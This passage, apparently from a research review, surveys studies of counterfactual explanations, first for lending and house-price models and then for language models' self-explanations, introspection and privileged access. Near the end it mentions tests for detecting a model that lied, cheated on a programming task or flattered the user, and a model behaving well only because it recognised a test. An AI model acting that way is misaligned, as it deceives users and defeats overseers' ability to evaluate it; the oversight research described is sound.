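This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments, and here people's own ratings rose along with their scores. However, the questions favoured people who saw ranges, because they could read off which feature was closest to causing a refusal instead of having to guess from a single value. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 assumed that an application close to the counterfactual would probably succeed, much as Günther and colleagues suspected applicants would. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a chart made no significant difference to understanding, but people answered faster with charts than with sentences.

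Röber and colleagues found much weaker effects when they compared ranges with single counterfactuals, feature-importance scores and no explanation. Their 236 participants first estimated house prices while looking at a model's prediction and its explanation. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation. The improvement was about 0.16 on a standardised scale for ranges and 0.12 for single counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, though they conclude that ranges are superior. When participants later predicted the model's estimates without help, no group did better than any other.

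In the last part of the study, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the model's significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, unless the researchers hid some of the house's features. Relying on the model was usually wise because it made smaller errors than the participants. But the study used only one model, so we can't tell whether ranges would also make people trust a bad one. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Upadhyay and colleagues cite one by Lee and Chew in which clinicians and laypeople relied less on a system's wrong assessments when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. Warren and colleagues cite another, by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations still tended to follow a blood-sugar app's advice when it was wrong.

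### What happens when the decision is real

Most of these experiments paid online volunteers a few pounds or dollars for less than half an hour's work. The career counsellors could earn at most ten cents extra for each student. Someone who urgently needs a loan might read an explanation more carefully, so a method that did badly in an experiment might do better in practice. But the applicant might also ignore the explanation, out of anger at the refusal or distrust of the lender.

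Paying participants more would not remove the other differences between these experiments and a real loan refusal. Participants in the alcohol experiments saw 16 or 40 explanations before their test, whereas a refused borrower usually gets one. She will learn less about the model as a whole than they did, but she only needs to predict what it will do with her own file. Most of the studies tested whether people could judge many different cases. Making a workable plan matters more to her, and the internship task did test that, but the plan was for an imaginary student and nobody had to carry it out.

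Professionals don't necessarily pay more attention to counterfactuals than volunteers do. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study of judges who assessed defendants before trial. The judges misinterpreted the counterfactuals at first, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

No one in these studies received a counterfactual about a real decision that affected them. American lenders could cheaply run a study with real decisions, because they already give refused applicants a list of reasons, either automatically or on request. A lender could add a counterfactual to a randomly chosen half of its refusal notices, then compare how many people in each group reapply, get a loan and repay it. It would also need to ask applicants what they gave up to follow the advice, since its records would not show that.

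## Counterfactual explanations of language models

A bank could replace its scoring model with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It could give the model a written loan application and ask whether to approve the loan. The factual input is then the text of the application, and a counterfactual is an edited version that leads to a different answer.

There is no natural way to measure the distance between two texts. If we count changed words, "The film was not terrible" is close to "The film was terrible", although it means the opposite. A paraphrase in entirely new words is far away. There are also too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 50-word film review has about 2.5 million one-word replacements and three trillion two-word replacements. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an edit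 may change only how often an answer comes up.

Programs usually search for edits by replacing keywords, for example "terrible" with "great", and running the model on each new text until the decision changes (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*). Other programs use a second language model to suggest the edits. Both methods check that the edit changes the decision, but neither can prove that no smaller edit would work.

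### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A quicker way to get a counterfactual explanation of a language model's decision is to ask the model for one. This is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have led to a prediction of low risk, and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would have. To check this, the doctor has to enter the changed case in a new conversation, because the earlier prediction could otherwise influence the model.

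No one can check whether an edit to free text is the smallest possible, so Mayne and colleagues used small tables that contain every possible case. One table combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 people, and the models had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The others covered house prices and heart disease. A template turned each row into sentences, and seven language models classified every row, which revealed each model's entire decision boundary. The researchers then asked each model to edit each row so that the model's own prediction would change.

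These are the results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The overshoot is how much further the answer was from the original row than the closest counterfactual, as a share of the largest distance in the table:

| Data | Overshoot, any counterfactual | Closest one found | Overshoot, smallest edit requested | Closest one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4% | 2% | 26% |
| House prices | 42% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
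| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

When o3 could give any counterfactual, all its answers were valid, but its 16% overshoot on the income data is equivalent to about 25 unnecessary years of age. When the task was to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of o3's answers were the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. The model would value such a house above $1.5 million, but the user learns almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

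When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, only about 40% of o3's answers were valid, and the overshoots in the table are averages over those valid answers. Average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36% on the income data. No model found the closest counterfactual for more than 32% of the rows in any table.

Some of this drop is expected, since slightly misjudging where the boundary lies invalidates about half of the answers aimed exactly at it. But only 15% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers on house prices were valid, so its edits were consistently too small. The overshoot covers only valid answers, so it doesn't show how far the invalid ones fell short.

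### Why the answers miss the boundary

To find the cause, Mayne and colleagues first checked whether rewording the question moved the model's decision boundary. With Llama, 91% of the invalid answers on the income data stayed invalid under all 50 wordings, so an unstable boundary explains few of the failures. They then tested whether models could calculate the distance. Gemma 2 picked the nearest of four houses only 58% of the time, but o3 always got it right, so poor arithmetic cannot explain o3's results.

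The remaining possible explanation is that models are poor at predicting their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out before it answers. The model calculated distances correctly but treated the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't examine. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

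All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so the percentages may be out of date. However, the more capable models among the seven did not do consistently better.

An answer that overshoots can still be a useful starting point for a search. Suppose the model in the heart disease example switches to low risk at a blood pressure of 128. The doctor knows that 135 gives high risk and 110 gives low risk, so she can try the midpoint and keep halving the gap. Five runs narrow the gap to less than one unit, provided the prediction switches only once between 110 and 135.

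### Explanations that help someone predict the model

A model that cannot locate its boundary may still give useful reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
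2. An observer sees the question, the answer and a similar case, and predicts the model's answer to the similar case.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The model answers the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

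If an observer predicts 75 of 100 cases correctly without explanations and 82 with them, the gain is 7/25 = 28%. For an observer who started at 90, seven more correct predictions would be a gain of 70%, because there were only ten errors to remove. A negative gain means that the explanations misled the observer on average.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. The observers were five other language models. Explanations helped for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%, and in absolute terms the observers' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The results don't show whether people would benefit as much.

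Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predictions of diabetes.

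Some errors are unavoidable because the models are inconsistent. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so better explanations could have removed many of the remaining errors.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small models questions about short passages and had another model predict their answers to further questions on the same passages. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points. Self-generated counterfactuals are also written after the answer, so they may similarly do little to improve predictions.

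### How both results can hold

The two studies by Mayne and his colleagues seem to disagree about whether language models can explain themselves because they set different tasks. A counterfactual has to be an input on the other side of the model's decision boundary, and a minimal one has to be just across it. An ordinary explanation only has to identify which features affected the decision and in which direction.

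In the heart disease example, the explanation "mainly because of his high blood pressure" lets an observer guess that the same man with normal blood pressure would get the other prediction, even if the model cannot identify 128 as the value at which its prediction switches. The second study also grouped numbers into categories, such as "normal blood pressure", so the observers never had to work out an exact threshold. A gain of 37% is a good result on that test even though 63% of the errors remain, whereas a counterfactual is either valid or not.

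The second study also used newer models, which may account for part of the difference. Researchers could test this by asking the same models for both minimal counterfactuals and ordinary explanations of the same cases.

### Training on the effects of edits

If models are bad at predicting their own decisions because no one trains them to do it, developers could train them on the results of real edits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that collects such results automatically:

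1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. A second model, the investigator, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator forms hypotheses about the cause, edits the prompt to test them, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

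In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses, probably because the names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range, which is not how the function used them. When the investigator changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

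Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a yes/no question about whether it would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. They discarded the cases in between. They trained two models on about 40,000 of these questions each, then tested them on a kind that was not in the training data. Each test prompt included a hint, such as the user's own opinion on a moral question or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question, and the models had to predict whether removing the hint would change their answer.

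These accuracies follow from the error rates in the paper, and guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model with no special training, answered the same questions after reading the conversation:

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
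| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, while the large model almost never did. Training improved both models, but only the small model beat Opus, and only on user opinions.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful because they could reveal causes nobody had thought to test. The large model became about nine points better at identifying when a hint had influenced its answer, roughly the same gain as on the yes/no questions. The small model did not improve. For new behaviours found by CHIVE, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific causes that were often wrong.

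This result is less favourable than that of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, probably because the task is harder. A patient's record has about ten features that could matter, whereas a long conversation has far more possible causes. A yes/no question gives the model a possible cause to judge, but to give an open explanation the model must first find the cause itself.

Predicting the effect of an edit has little practical value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues treat it as practice for questions that nobody can check this way. They also gave Opus three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none improved its predictions.

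### Explanations that follow the model as it changes

Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour. The training examples describe the model at the start of training, so a model that learned them perfectly would explain an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that models can avoid this.

They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint or some other cue, while a penalty kept its ordinary answers close to those of the original model. Training minimised

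error in explanations + λ × (difference from the original model's answers)

The penalty did not prevent all changes in the model's answers. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the explanation in the training example is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer.

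When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of requests. No training example had described the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the model's answers changed more, and its explanations matched its original behaviour better than its new behaviour.

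The researchers copied the model's internal activity from one prompt to another, one position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. The model therefore seems to produce the explanation partly with the same computation that produces the answer.

It is less clear when coupling occurs. When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong, coupling occurred only if at least about 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour. But it also occurred when they used explanations of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself then fell from 88% to 69%. So 70% cannot be a general threshold. Guo and colleagues also report that an experiment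 with different learning rates went against their hypothesis.

If the effect is reliable, developers would not have to collect new explanations each time further training changes a model. In one test, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, and 90.5% of its explanations of these answers were correct. However, each model learned to explain only one kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty with CHIVE's much more varied questions, and the penalty did not improve the model's predictions.

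### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that is unavailable to an outsider. A model trained on its own behaviour might lack such access and learn only facts about that behaviour that any other model could learn too. The standard test, from *Looking Inward* (2024), trains two models on identical data about one of them. If that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, it must be using information that the data do not contain.

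*Looking Inward* found such an advantage when models predicted what they would do in hypothetical situations. But, as Karvonen and colleagues report, it found none when models predicted the effect of hints.

Two later studies used the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reached opposite conclusions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that each model learned to explain the effect of removing a hint better for its own prompts than for the other model's. Karvonen and colleagues trained each model on about 24,000 of CHIVE's questions and found that Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did.

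The main difference is the variety of the questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model must learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from private information, and that this takes more data when the questions are varied. The effect may also be fragile. A third possibility is that the benefit appears with less data rather than more. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models in the 2025 study needed much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain others. If so, an outsider may catch up when it has enough examples. Repeating both experiments with different amounts of data would show which explanation is right.

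Another objection is that the outsider may be too different from the model it predicts. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model could predict itself best because the two models were trained differently, not because it introspects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes that paper's main experiment, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. It accepts that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but not that they are aware of how they process information, so part of the disagreement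 is about what counts as access.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues studied the question without training any models, by replacing each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. In all five model families, the original explanations helped observers more, with a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had no data about the original model. Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, and each one's reasons will best predict that doctor's next diagnosis. Most of the gain also remained after the swap. For Claude 4.5, for example, it fell from 30% to 28%. In their summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves during training instead of introspecting.

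*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage so far. Its method adds a separate role, called the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the model has done or would do. The tests included detecting whether the model had lied, cheated on a programming task or changed its opinion to please the user. The score is the probability that the observer rates a random case of bad behaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer scored 0.907, while two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

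That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of privileged access. A more capable outside model scored 0.828 by reading the conversations, without any of this training. The two trained outsiders therefore did much worse than an outsider can, perhaps because what they had learned did not transfer to the new tests. The observer's lead over the best outsider is about 0.08 instead of more than 0.2, and some of that smaller lead may come from training that the best outsider did not have.

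Introspective coupling is harder to explain without privileged access. An outsider trained on the same examples would learn about the original model but not about how its behaviour had changed since. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour was not just easier for any model to predict. But their experiments used narrow questions about single cues, as did the 2025 study that found an advantage for the same pair of models.

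Any test of this kind must rule out the possibility that the answer is obvious from the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined studies in which models appeared to report their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input did as well as the models or better. Comparing the model with an outside model guards against this problem, if the outside model is good enough at the task.

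Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A model might predict its response to an edited prompt by processing that prompt internally as if it had received it, without representing anything about its own states. That would be enough for a counterfactual explanation, since the doctor only needs to know what the model would have predicted at a blood pressure of 127.

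She can also find that out by running the model again. Privileged access would matter more for questions that a simple edit to the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that explanations are most valuable in such cases, but nobody can check those explanations by changing the prompt.
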